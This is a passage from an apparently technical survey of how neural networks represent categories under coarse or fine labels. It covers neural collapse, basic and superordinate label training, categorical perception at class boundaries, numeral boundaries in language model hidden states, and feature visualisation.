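The measure of collapse can be close to zero while this structure remains. Suppose two labels are 10 units apart, the dogs and airplanes under one label have centres 0.1 apart, and individual images scatter by about 0.01 around their centre. Relative to the distance between labels, the label has collapsed to a point, but the dog and airplane centres are still ten times as far apart as the scatter. A linear classifier can tell the two groups apart by putting a large weight on that small difference.

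To measure how much information about the ten original classes remained, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the classes without using their labels. Within each of the five labels, they compressed the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and split the result into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten clusters from the full last-layer representations. They scored it on the original test set, matching clusters to classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy. The classifier was more than 93 per cent accurate, about the same as a network of the same kind trained on all ten labels. If the representations had preserved only the five labels, it would have scored about 50 per cent. This accuracy is better evidence than the t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups. However,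 the procedure relied on knowing that each label covered exactly two classes.

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They split each class at random into two, giving twenty labels, so a network had to assign different labels to images with no systematic difference. Its representations began to form ten clusters early in training and later moved towards twenty, but the two halves of each class remained closer to each other than to other classes. The network therefore still grouped images by the broader class when only its parts had labels. This is an easy case, because the two halves contain the same kind of thing, whereas dogs and horses are only partly alike.

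### How a hidden layer can separate members with the same label

Yang and colleagues prove a version of the result for a small artificial problem. The inputs come from four clusters with random noise. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length τ. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs. Each hidden unit outputs z³/3 as long as its weighted input z stays small. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the hidden units, starting from small random values.

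Let ζ be the product of a unit's weights with the centre of one cluster, so that ζ is the unit's weighted input from a noise-free member. For a cluster labelled +1, the training rule gives approximately

dζ/dt = (τ²/8) ζ².

The right-hand side is never negative, so ζ never falls. If ζ starts out positive, it grows faster and faster, and if it starts out negative, it rises more and more slowly towards zero. Suppose a unit has ζ = 0.1 for cluster 1 and −0.1 for cluster 2. With time measured in units of 8/τ², the solution is ζ(t) = 1/(1/ζ(0) − t), so at t = 8 the two values are 0.5 and −0.056. The unit's outputs are then about 0.04 for cluster 1 and −0.00006 for cluster 2, so it in effect detects cluster 1. About a quarter of the units start with this combination of signs, and another quarter start with the reverse. The two clusters therefore activate different units, although the labels do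 not distinguish them.

The theorem states that, with high probability, two inputs from cluster 1 end up much closer together in the hidden layer than an input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2. It assumes that there are far more input dimensions than training examples and that the output weights never change. The proof covers only a limited period of training, while the units' inputs are still small. The theorem explains how members with a common label can become separate, but not why they stay separate through long training.

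In practice, the finer classes do not always stay separate. Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The strength of this structure also depended on the learning rate and on the penalty for large weights.

### Imposed classes and natural ones

The class "airplane or dog" meets several of the criteria for a represented category. A probe can decode it, its members cluster tightly, and the network's output depends on it. Yet the grouping is arbitrary, so a tight cluster in a classifier's last layer may be entirely due to the label. The network still represents dogs and airplanes differently, because a simple classifier can tell them apart.

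Natural superclasses gave a less clear result. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five classes. In the last layer, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped, but were separate from the other invertebrates in their superclass. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random, the classes within each random superclass were much easier to tell apart.

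A common label may erase small differences and leave large ones. But bicycles and motorcycles look alike, so they might overlap somewhat under any labels. Isolating the effect of the label would require comparing the same pair in a network trained on all 100 labels. The evidence here is also limited to t-SNE plots, with no accuracy figure like the one for CIFAR-10.

### Training on basic-level labels

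A broader label may also change how a network represents things the label does not describe. The early experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard 1,000 classes are mostly narrow and include about 120 dog breeds. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) grouped the 1,000 classes into 308 basic-level classes, such as "dog" and "bird", with help from online workers. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the 308 classes and then on the original 1,000.

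Their measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Training before the final 1,000-class stage | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories, chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level classes, new output weights | 81.48% |
| 308 basic-level classes, output weights copied to the narrower classes | 82.14% |

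Longer training alone produced about half of the two-point gain. Basic-level training added 0.32 points, and copying the output weights, so that every breed started with the weights for "dog", added another 0.66. Wang and Cottrell call the gains small. The benefit was clearer when they reused the network's features on two other image collections, but only if the network had gone on to train on the 1,000 narrow classes.

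*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) used the same two sets of labels but examined the representations. InceptionV3's representations of dogs formed several separate groups after training on the narrow labels and one tight group after training on the basic ones, as expected, since "dog" was now a label. More surprisingly, hierarchical clustering of the basic-level network's representations also produced a branch of natural things and a branch of artificial ones, although neither was a label. Dogs, which make up over 10 per cent of ImageNet, formed a third branch. The network trained on narrow labels showed no clear hierarchy.

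Peterson and colleagues then compared the networks with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 images. The network trained on basic labels accounted for 57 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and the one trained on narrow labels accounted for 38 per cent. Networks that started with one set of labels and had the other added later accounted for 57 per cent when the basic labels came last and 41 per cent when the narrow labels did.

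These differences may not be due to the labels alone. Peterson and colleagues used an existing network trained on narrow labels but trained the basic-level network themselves, so other details of training may have differed. They also note that an earlier, comparable network trained only on narrow labels had matched the ratings about as well as their basic-level network.

Peterson and colleagues' last test copied an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, in which people see one or more examples of a "dax" and choose what else is a dax. People often include other breeds of dog after seeing one Dalmatian, but less so after seeing three. Peterson and colleagues made the strength of generalization to a new image proportional to e^(−nd), where d is the image's distance from the average of the n examples. The network trained on narrow labels extended the word to other breeds only very weakly, while the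 networks trained on basic labels extended it much more strongly, as people do.

The narrowing after three examples, however, comes largely from the n in the formula. If another breed lies 0.5 further away than another Dalmatian does, it receives 61 per cent as much generalization as that Dalmatian after one example and 22 per cent after three, with the distances unchanged, so only the breadth of generalization after a single example is good evidence about the labels.

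### Superordinate labels first

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, studied training with superordinate labels, which are one level above basic labels. They used four schedules to train a small network, with about a million weights, on photographs from 30 basic classes in ten superordinate classes, such as mammal, fruit and vehicle. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained afterwards on each network's features, and the average correlation between the network's similarity matrix and the matrices from brain scans of three people.

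| Labels used in training | Superordinate accuracy | Basic accuracy | Correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 90% | 87% | 0.496 |
| Superordinate only | 93% | 80% | 0.422 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 94% | 85% | 0.503 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 93% | 86% | 0.538 |

The network trained only on superordinate labels never had to distinguish a lion from a gazelle, but a linear classifier could still identify the basic class from its representations 80 per cent of the time. Knowing only the superordinate class would give about 33 per cent, because each contains three basic classes. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result and extends it to natural groupings. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the most similar average representation, basic accuracy fell to 66 per cent, so the basic class was easier to decode with a linear classifier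 than from overall similarity.

Training on superordinate labels and then basic ones produced the most robust network, with a clear advantage on images with added noise or blur. It was often no better than the others on images that had been shifted, rotated or changed in brightness, and severe distortions still cut its accuracy by about half. It also led in the brain comparison, but it was significantly better only than the network trained on superordinate labels alone.

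Ahn and colleagues also asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three objects. When only two of the objects belonged to the same superordinate class, the networks with superordinate training matched people's choices about 90 per cent of the time, and the basic-only network matched them 87 per cent of the time. When all three belonged to the same class, both two-stage networks matched people's choices 62 per cent of the time and the basic-only network 56 per cent, but this difference was not significant.

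Some of the benefit may come from starting with any coarse task, even one whose classes are not real superordinate categories. The researchers made up meaningless classes, such as one that grouped flute, lemon and lion, and trained a network on those before the basic labels. This network was at times about as robust as the one that had started with real superordinate classes, and about as close to the brain data.

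### Eight classes instead of a thousand

A larger experiment suggests that broad labels can be enough even without a later stage of narrow ones. In the preprint *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs, using between 2 and 64 classes. To create the classes, they found the directions along which an existing network's representations of the images varied most, then split the images at the median along each direction, so that three directions gave eight classes. A comparison network had the same design and training but used the original 1,000 labels.

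Networks trained with as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in similarity to activity in higher visual areas of humans and macaques. They fitted human judgements much better than the 1,000-class network did. These judgements came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices covering 1,854 kinds of object. The eight-class network fitted them better than every pretrained model in the comparison, and better than the 1,000-class network for 82 per cent of the objects. Its representations formed distinct groups for animals, food and vehicles. The advantage over 1,000-class training also appeared in three more modern architectures, though each condition had only one trained network.

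Many of the labels came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so the networks trained on them may have picked up some of CLIP's organization. Mehta and Bonner therefore also built eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes did slightly worse than training on the CLIP classes, but it still equalled 1,000-class training on the human brain data and beat it on the judgements. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values resembled the brain data less than an untrained network did.

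Ahn's meaningless classes may have succeeded despite this result because they kept all the lemons together and all the lions together, and because basic-level training followed. A split by brightness can put two lemons in different classes. A coarse label may do little harm if it combines whole natural classes, and much more if it cuts across them.

The comparison with human judgements also favours networks that separate broad categories strongly. Even the scores for individual objects compare each object with all the others, so a network can do well by placing animals far from vehicles, even if it doesn't arrange the animals among themselves as people do. Ahn's triplets from a single superordinate class test that finer structure more directly, and the differences on those triplets were not significant.

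Mehta and Bonner derived four broad classes from the representations of the original AlexNet, which was trained on 1,000 classes. The four classes overlapped when plotted along that network's two main directions of variation. In a similar network trained on the four labels, they occupied separate regions. Keeping only the leading directions of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce this organization. Training on broad classes can thus make an existing distinction dominate the distances between representations.

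### Sub-concepts that nobody labelled

If the members of a category remain distinguishable under a broad label, it should be possible to find them without knowing them in advance. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) does this with a method called concept splitting. The method starts with a network that learns labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and uses them to predict a final answer. For each image, the network produces a vector for each concept and a probability that the concept is present.

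The researchers collect the vectors from images in which the network detects vegetables and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This second network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned features. One feature may be active mainly for onions and another for carrots. Each feature becomes a new label, and the researchers train a hierarchical network with the new labels placed under the old one. They repeat the process separately for the images without vegetables.

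They tested the method on five datasets with known finer concepts that they had withheld from the first network. The score was the probability that the final network ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across the datasets. A control network with the same architecture but no labels for the sub-concepts scored between 0.73 and 0.88, lower than the method on every dataset. The method's averages somewhat overstate its performance, because they include only discovered features that matched a known concept with a score above 0.7.

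ImageNet had no such answer key, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the results. They accepted the automatically generated name as an example of the parent concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9 per cent of cases, against 4.0 per cent for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8 per cent of cases, against 0.9 per cent for random images. The method therefore finds many meaningful sub-concepts, but also many that people do not recognize.

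Hill's result is weaker evidence than Yang's CIFAR-10 experiment that a network trained only on broad labels still distinguishes the categories within them. Yang's network learned from only the five merged labels, while Hill's networks also learn to predict a final answer, which may reward finer distinctions. If the answer is a bird's species, for example, recording more about its wings than the concept labels require can help the network predict it.

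Hill and colleagues also corrected the hierarchical network's sub-concepts by hand and observed its final answers. Accuracy often rose, although some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced it. The hierarchical network therefore uses many of the sub-concepts, but it was trained on them as labels, so the result does not show that the original network used them too. Concept splitting adds only one level below the labelled concepts. A follow-up, *Digging Deeper* (2026), aims to remove this limit with an architecture for deeper hierarchies.

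## How the boundary between classes enters the representation

Giving airplanes and dogs the same label makes their representations more similar, but not identical. Labels may also have a more local effect on the distances between items near the edge of a class. Psychologists first noticed such an effect in speech. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, describe a 1957 experiment in which Liberman and colleagues synthesized sounds that changed in even steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than one "ba" from another, even when the physical difference was the same. Later researchers found similar effects with colours, musical intervals and morphed faces. In speech, the effect follows the sound categories of the listener's language, so learning must contribute to it.

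This stretching of distances across a class boundary is called categorical perception. Researchers can test a network for it by using inputs that change in even steps, as the speech sounds did, or by comparing distances before and after training.

### What the training loss rewards

If a network's activity is noisy, so that it varies slightly each time the same image comes in, similar images become hard to tell apart. Well inside a class, confusing one dog with another leaves the label unchanged. Near the boundary, an equally small confusion can change the label from dog to cat. A network with limited precision should therefore represent images near the boundary more precisely than those well inside a class.

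Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive this from cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize. For each example the loss is −ln g, where g is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Their result can be rearranged to give the average loss as

H(Y) − I(Y;R) + D.

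H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before the network receives an image, which is 0.69 for two equally common labels. R is the activity of the last hidden layer, and the mutual information I(Y;R) is how much knowing R reduces that uncertainty. D is the extra loss from an output layer that makes imperfect use of R. H(Y) depends only on the data, and D is zero with the best possible output layer, so the hidden layers can then lower the loss only by raising the mutual information.

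The next step is to find where the network loses information. Assume that everything relevant to the label can be summarized by a few coordinates, and for simplicity by one, x, which might run from a typical 4 to a typical 9. For a wide layer with little noise,

I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx,

where p(x) is how common each value of x is. The integral is the information lost to noise. Its two ingredients are both Fisher informations, a statistician's measure of how sharply a set of probabilities changes as x changes.

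The categorical Fisher information measures how quickly class membership changes:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x), summed over the classes y,

where P(y|x) is the probability of class y at x and P′ is its slope. It depends on the data alone. The neural Fisher information, F_code(x), measures how quickly the network's activity changes. Formally, it is the average of −∂² ln P(r|x)/∂x² over the possible activities r. If each unit has an average activity f_i(x) and independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², it becomes

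F_code(x) = (1/σ²) Σ f_i′(x)².

The sum is the squared speed at which the whole vector of activities moves as x changes. The square root of F_code is therefore a local distance, measured in units of noise, between the representations of neighbouring inputs. It also determines how well an observer who makes the best use of the activity can tell those inputs apart.

To lose little information, the network needs a large F_code wherever F_cat is large. If its activities or weights are limited, it can't make F_code very large everywhere, and the best F_code depends on the kind of limit. Under some limits, including one based on the total information the layer carries about x, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat. Under others, it is proportional to a lower power of F_cat, such as the square root when the average of F_code is fixed.

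### A boundary in one dimension

With two classes, let the probability of the first be a logistic curve of slope k, P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), so that the boundary is at x = 0. Its slope is P′ = kP(1 − P), and the second class has the same slope with the opposite sign. The definition then gives

F_cat = P′²/P + P′²/(1 − P) = P′²/[P(1 − P)] = k²P(1 − P).

F_cat is 0.25k² at the boundary and 0.0475k² where P is 0.95, which is about 5.3 times smaller. If F_code is proportional to F_cat, local distances are √5.3, or about 2.3, times larger at the boundary than where P is 0.95. Under the square-root rule, they are only about 1.5 times larger.

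| Probability of the first class | F_cat | Local distance, F_code proportional to F_cat | Local distance, F_code proportional to √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25k² | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875k² | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475k² | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099k² | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The distances in the table are relative to those at the boundary. Two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes of equal width produce exactly this logistic curve. With centres at −0.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, k is 4. Consider two pairs of inputs that each differ by 0.5. One pair, −0.25 and 0.25, straddles the boundary, and the other, 0.5 and 1, lies on one side of it. When F_code equals F_cat, the local distances add up to 0.96 for the first pair and 0.44 for the second, so the straddling pair is more than twice as far apart in the network.

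The largest stretch need not fall exactly on the boundary. In general, F_cat = P(1 − P) × L′², where L is the log odds of one class against the other. For classes of equal width, L is a straight line, and F_cat peaks where P is 0.5. If one class is wider, L curves and gets steeper towards that class, so the peak shifts towards that class too. For example, if the classes are centred at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, they are equally likely at x = −0.09, but F_cat peaks at about x = 0.005, where the wider class has a probability of 0.60. F_cat is only 4 per cent higher there than at the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the shift is usually this small, though it can be large if one class is much wider than the other.

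### Tests on Gaussian classes and handwritten digits

The derivation requires wide layers, weak noise and overlapping classes, so it is worth checking in networks that only roughly meet these conditions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on three overlapping Gaussian classes in a plane. They added noise to the last hidden layer, which let them compute F_code exactly. After training, F_code was largest along the boundaries. Near a boundary, the activity changed much more when the input moved across the boundary than when it moved alongside it, so the representation was stretched mainly in one direction.

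The next experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units. To turn a 4 gradually into a 9, it used a second network, an autoencoder, trained to compress digits into a short code and reconstruct them. Mixing the codes of a real 4 and a real 9 in changing proportions gave a series of 31 images that all looked like plausible digits. Mixing the pixels directly would only have superimposed one digit on the other. In the trained classifier, F_code peaked where the answer switched from 4 to 9. The curve was an average over ten training runs. A series from 1 to 7 and a classifier with four hidden layers gave similar results.

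These experiments confirm where the stretch occurs better than how large it is. The match between F_code and F_cat was qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the factor in real networks is closer to 2.3 or 1.5. Neural collapse would be a more extreme case, in which distances within each label shrink to almost nothing. The cosine distance between the activities for neighbouring images followed nearly the same curve as F_code, apart from its scale. This is useful in practice because cosine distance is much easier to compute in a deep network than F_code, and the earlier experiments had relied on it.

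### From the first layer to the last

In those earlier experiments, first reported in a 2020 preprint, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured the effect at each layer. They made many series between pairs of digits and aligned them at the point where the network assigned both digits equal probability. In a network with three hidden layers, distance peaked at that point in every layer, and the peak grew with depth. In an untrained network, the distances along the series from 4 to 9 were roughly flat.

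The results for the early layers were clearer in a convolutional network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. The test images morphed from one dog to a cat, then to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first dog, so some stretches of the series crossed the class boundary and others stayed within a class. In the last hidden layer, the distance between neighbouring images peaked at the boundary, and neighbouring images within a class were barely distinguishable. The later convolutional layers showed the same peak but kept some differences within classes.

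The first convolutional layers had no such peak. Their largest distance occurred where a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth, which was also one of the largest changes in the image itself. The upper layers did not respond to the tongue. In this network, the early layers mostly reflected differences in the input, and the stretching at the boundary appeared in later layers.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found the same pattern in VGG16, a much larger network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compared the distribution of distances between images of the same class with that for images of different classes. In an untrained copy, the two distributions were equally separated at every depth. In the trained network, the separation started near the untrained level and rose to its highest value in the last two hidden layers. Because this comparison measures clustering by class, the morphed series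 are better evidence of stretching at a boundary.

All these boundaries separated classes that the network had learned to label, but a broader class may have no label of its own. Suppose a network has the labels dog, cat and truck. If the probabilities change as steeply between dog and cat as between dog and truck, F_cat is equally large at both boundaries, and the loss does not favor stretching the second one more. A peak between dog and truck would therefore be poor evidence for a represented class "animal". The peak between dog and cat, at an equal difference in the input, is the relevant baseline. If the only labels were "animal" and "vehicle", F_cat would be zero along a path on which one animal turned into another, so a peak there would have to come from the images.

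### When labels change little

A network may not need to move classes farther apart if its inputs already separate them. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) explored this in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, using a small network trained in two stages. The network first learned to reconstruct its inputs without labels, then to sort them into two classes. They measured the average distances between hidden representations after each stage, counting an increase between classes as separation and a decrease within classes as compression.

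Each input was a list of N features, each with a value of 1 or −1. The two classes always differed on k of these features, and the rest were random. With N = 20 and k = 10, two items from different classes are typically 7.7 apart at the input, and two from the same class are 4.5 apart. With k = 1, the distances are 6.5 and 6.2, so the classes are almost completely intermixed.

When many features distinguished the classes, the first stage already separated them, and learning the labels barely changed the distances. With fewer such features, learning the labels produced more separation and compression. At the lowest values of k, the separation weakened again. Thériault and colleagues attribute this to the network discarding so many irrelevant dimensions that all distances shrank.

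They compare the easy case to a person who has looked at many cats and cars without knowing their names. The two kinds already look so different that learning the names would barely change how different they look. Similarly, a network could distinguish animals from vehicles perfectly and show hardly any stretching caused by the labels. The absence of categorical perception is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a class.

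### Numerals in six language models

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) examined whether language models represent numbers as further apart when they have different numbers of digits. Nobody had trained the models to classify numbers by digit count. The study covers six open models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion weights. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who registered the main hypotheses before collecting data.

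Cacioli placed the numbers 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences, and computed the distance between every pair of numbers at each layer. He then ranked the pairs by distance and correlated this ranking with the ranking from each of five candidate models. The table gives each candidate's distances for two pairs, using natural logarithms.

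| Candidate model | Rule | 9 and 10 | 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Difference of logarithms | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Additive boundary | The same, plus 1 if the pair crosses the boundary | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Multiplicative boundary | The same, times (1 + γ) if the pair crosses the boundary | 0.11 × (1 + γ) | 0.81 |
| Categorical | 1 if the pair crosses the boundary, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | Ordinary difference | 1 | 5 |

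The main comparison was between the continuous and additive models. In the additive model, a bonus of 1 puts every pair that crosses the boundary further apart than every pair that does not. This is a strong prediction, yet the additive model fitted better in all six language models, at every layer chosen for the main analysis. A second test used numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100, and had the same outcome. The gains below are increases in average correlation relative to the continuous model. Language models receive text in pieces called tokens, and the fourth column shows whether a number takes up an extra token when it gains a digit.

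| Language model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Extra token at 10 and at 100 | Names the boundary at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | No | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | No | Not suited to the test |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | Yes | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | Yes | Roughly, at 11 to 12 |
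| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | Yes | No |

The larger gains at 100 do not necessarily mean a stronger boundary, because the continuous model alone left little room for improvement at 10. At its best layers, it reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 at 10, but only 0.14 to 0.44 at 100.

Consistent with the correlations, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. In a regression, crossing the boundary at 10 explained an average of 5 to 27 per cent of the variance in distances, depending on the language model, in addition to what the logarithms explained.

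Cacioli also tested false boundaries, where the number of digits does not change. At 15, using the numbers 11 to 19, the continuous model fitted better in all six language models. At 150, the additive model gained between 0.012 and 0.042, far less than at 100. The method therefore does not produce the boundary effects at arbitrary points on the number line.

The controls don't rule out that the model groups numbers by their first digit rather than by their number of digits. Every number in the two control ranges begins with 1, while at the real boundaries the first digit changes from 9 to 1 when the number of digits changes. Either grouping would therefore produce much the same results. Testing a boundary at 50 or 200, where only the first digit changes, would distinguish the two.

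### Input format or a learned distinction

Cacioli concludes that the format of the input is enough to create the boundary, without any concept of one-digit and two-digit numbers. He bases this partly on a comparison with temperature, where the boundary between cold and hot lay at about 22°C. The words differ across that boundary, but the numerals have the same format. For temperature, the additive model fitted worse than the continuous one in all six language models, with changes in fit between −0.009 and −0.069.

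This null result is weaker than it looks. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so many pairs on the cold side differed in format (a minus sign or a different number of digits), which could have hidden a modest effect of meaning. "Hot" also has no fixed threshold (22°C is warm for a room and cold for a bath), and Cacioli suggests trying sharper distinctions such as animacy. In four of the six language models, the result at the hot-cold boundary was less negative than at a meaningless boundary of 43°C (−0.009 against −0.063 in Qwen). The ranges differed, so this does not establish an effect of meaning, but it makes the null result less clear.

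Another control replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". The words produced no clear effect at the position corresponding to 10 when the prompt gave no order for them. When the prompt stated the order, the additive model gained between 0.004 and 0.017. This was much smaller than the gain for real numbers in most language models, but about half that gain in Llama-Instruct and Qwen. Some of the small gains at 10 may therefore come from the ordering alone.

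The two Llama models are the most informative about format. Gemma and Qwen receive 9 as one token and 10 as two, "1" and "0". For these models, the numbers 10 to 19 all start with the same token and are one token longer than 9, so the input itself already separates them from 9. Llama receives each of these numbers as a single token, and does the same for 99 and 100. (Cacioli's main text says at one point that every tokeniser changes at 100, but his supplementary table shows no change for Llama.) Yet Llama-Instruct gained 0.319 at 100, more than Mistral, Gemma or Qwen.

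Cacioli takes this to mean that the change in the number of characters is sufficient and that extra tokens only amplify its effect. But Llama receives one learned vector for "99" and another for "100", not their characters. Nothing in a single token indicates how many digits the number has, so the break must come from what Llama learned about how people use these numbers in text. For Llama, the evidence therefore favours a learned distinction over one built into the input. The distinction need not be a concept of digit count, since differences in the surrounding words could produce it, much as word co-occurrence can produce a hierarchy.

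The similarity between Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions does not favour the format explanation either. The break was present before instruction tuning, but by then the model had already learned from a vast amount of text. A better control would be an untrained copy of each model, like those Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used. If format alone were responsible, an untrained Gemma should show some break at 10 and an untrained Llama none.

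Their theory may also apply to language models more directly than the contrast between format and concept suggests. Language models minimize cross-entropy too, with the next token as the label. The theory would therefore predict a stretch at 100 if the next-token probabilities after "99" and after "100" differ more than those after "100" and after "101". Cacioli cites the theory but did not measure these probabilities.

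### Naming the class and using it

The last column of the table comes from a forced-choice task in which the instruction-tuned models classified each number as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10, and Qwen's switched slightly later. Llama's never crossed 50 per cent. Mistral's and Phi's stayed near 50 per cent once Cacioli averaged over the two orders of the answer options. The strength of the boundary in the hidden states did not predict how sharply a model's answers changed.

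This suggests that a network can stretch distances at a boundary without being able to name the classes on either side. The failures to name them are hard to interpret, though. Mistral had an extreme tendency to choose an option by its position, so its score may reflect trouble with the answer format more than an inability to distinguish digit counts. Only Qwen placed the boundary consistently when the question used other wordings, such as "small" and "large".

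In a second task, the models had to choose the larger of two numbers. The four more capable instruction-tuned models were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which left too few errors to analyse, so Cacioli measured their confidence as the gap between the scores for the two answers. For pairs with the same difference in logarithms, the gap was larger when the pair crossed the boundary. Llama-Instruct's average gap was 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 within a class. This pattern matches the distances between hidden states but doesn't show that those distances caused it.

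Cacioli tested for a causal effect by intervening on Llama-Instruct. He trained a linear probe to separate numbers below 10 from the others, then pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction. At layer 5, the strongest push raised confidence by 0.62, compared with an average change of 0.009 for equally large pushes in ten random directions. At layer 8, the strongest push lowered confidence by 0.24. At layers 16, 23 and 27, where the boundary was much clearer in the distances, the changes were 0.06 or less. Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones where the representation affects the output.

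That inference is uncertain because the pushes in later layers may simply have been weaker. The size of each push depended on the probe's weights, which tend to be smaller where the two groups lie further apart. The effect of the random pushes also fell, from 0.009 to about 0.002 or less. The direction is ambiguous too. Every one-digit number is smaller than every two-digit number, so a direction that separates the two classes also separates small numbers from large ones, and the task was to judge which number is larger. The early layers of Llama-Instruct do seem to use something along this direction, but it could be the number's size rather than its class.

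## Inspecting single units: feature visualisation and circuits in image networks

Probes and distances describe a whole layer at once, but researchers can also study a single unit by finding what activates it and tracing its incoming weights back to the previous layer. If a unit for dogs or animals receives input from units for particular kinds of dog or animal, or for eyes and fur, the weights should show how the network combines these into the broader category.

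Most of this work concerns convolutional networks trained on photographs. In these networks, "unit" usually means a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image to produce a map of how strongly the filter responds at each one. Many studies use InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which was trained to recognise ImageNet's narrow classes.

### Activation maximisation

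Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the image, in order to find a picture that excites a chosen unit as much as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. The search uses gradient ascent. It usually starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that helps, and repeats.

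Without the penalty, the result is mostly dense noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, sorts the remedies into three families:

- **Frequency penalties** blur the picture at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. They remove noise, but they also soften genuine edges.
- **Transformation robustness** shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after small changes.
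- **Learned priors** restrict the search with a model of real images, such as a second network that generates them. The pictures look the most realistic, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the prior.

Feature visualisation is useful because it can separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two excites a unit. A picture optimised to excite the unit could show eyes without a face, suggesting that the unit responds to the eyes.

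### One unit, several kinds of input

A single picture can mislead when a unit responds to more than one kind of input. The output unit for "grocery store" must respond to rows of fruit, to a cashier and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Gradient ascent may produce a picture of only one of these, or it may mix pieces of several into an incoherent scene. Restarting from new random noise rarely helps because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it usually leads to the same picture.

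They therefore chose the starting points from real photographs. For the unit of a labelled class, in a version of AlexNet, they did the following:

1. They took about 1,300 training images of the class and recorded each image's 4,096 activations in a late layer.
2. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and grouped the images into ten clusters.
3. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
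4. They ran activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

The grocery-store unit then produced separate pictures of produce, the inside of a shop and a storefront. The researchers chose the number ten, so the method doesn't count how many kinds of input a unit responds to. It can also miss a kind, as when a search that started from stuffed peppers drifted to a whole pepper.

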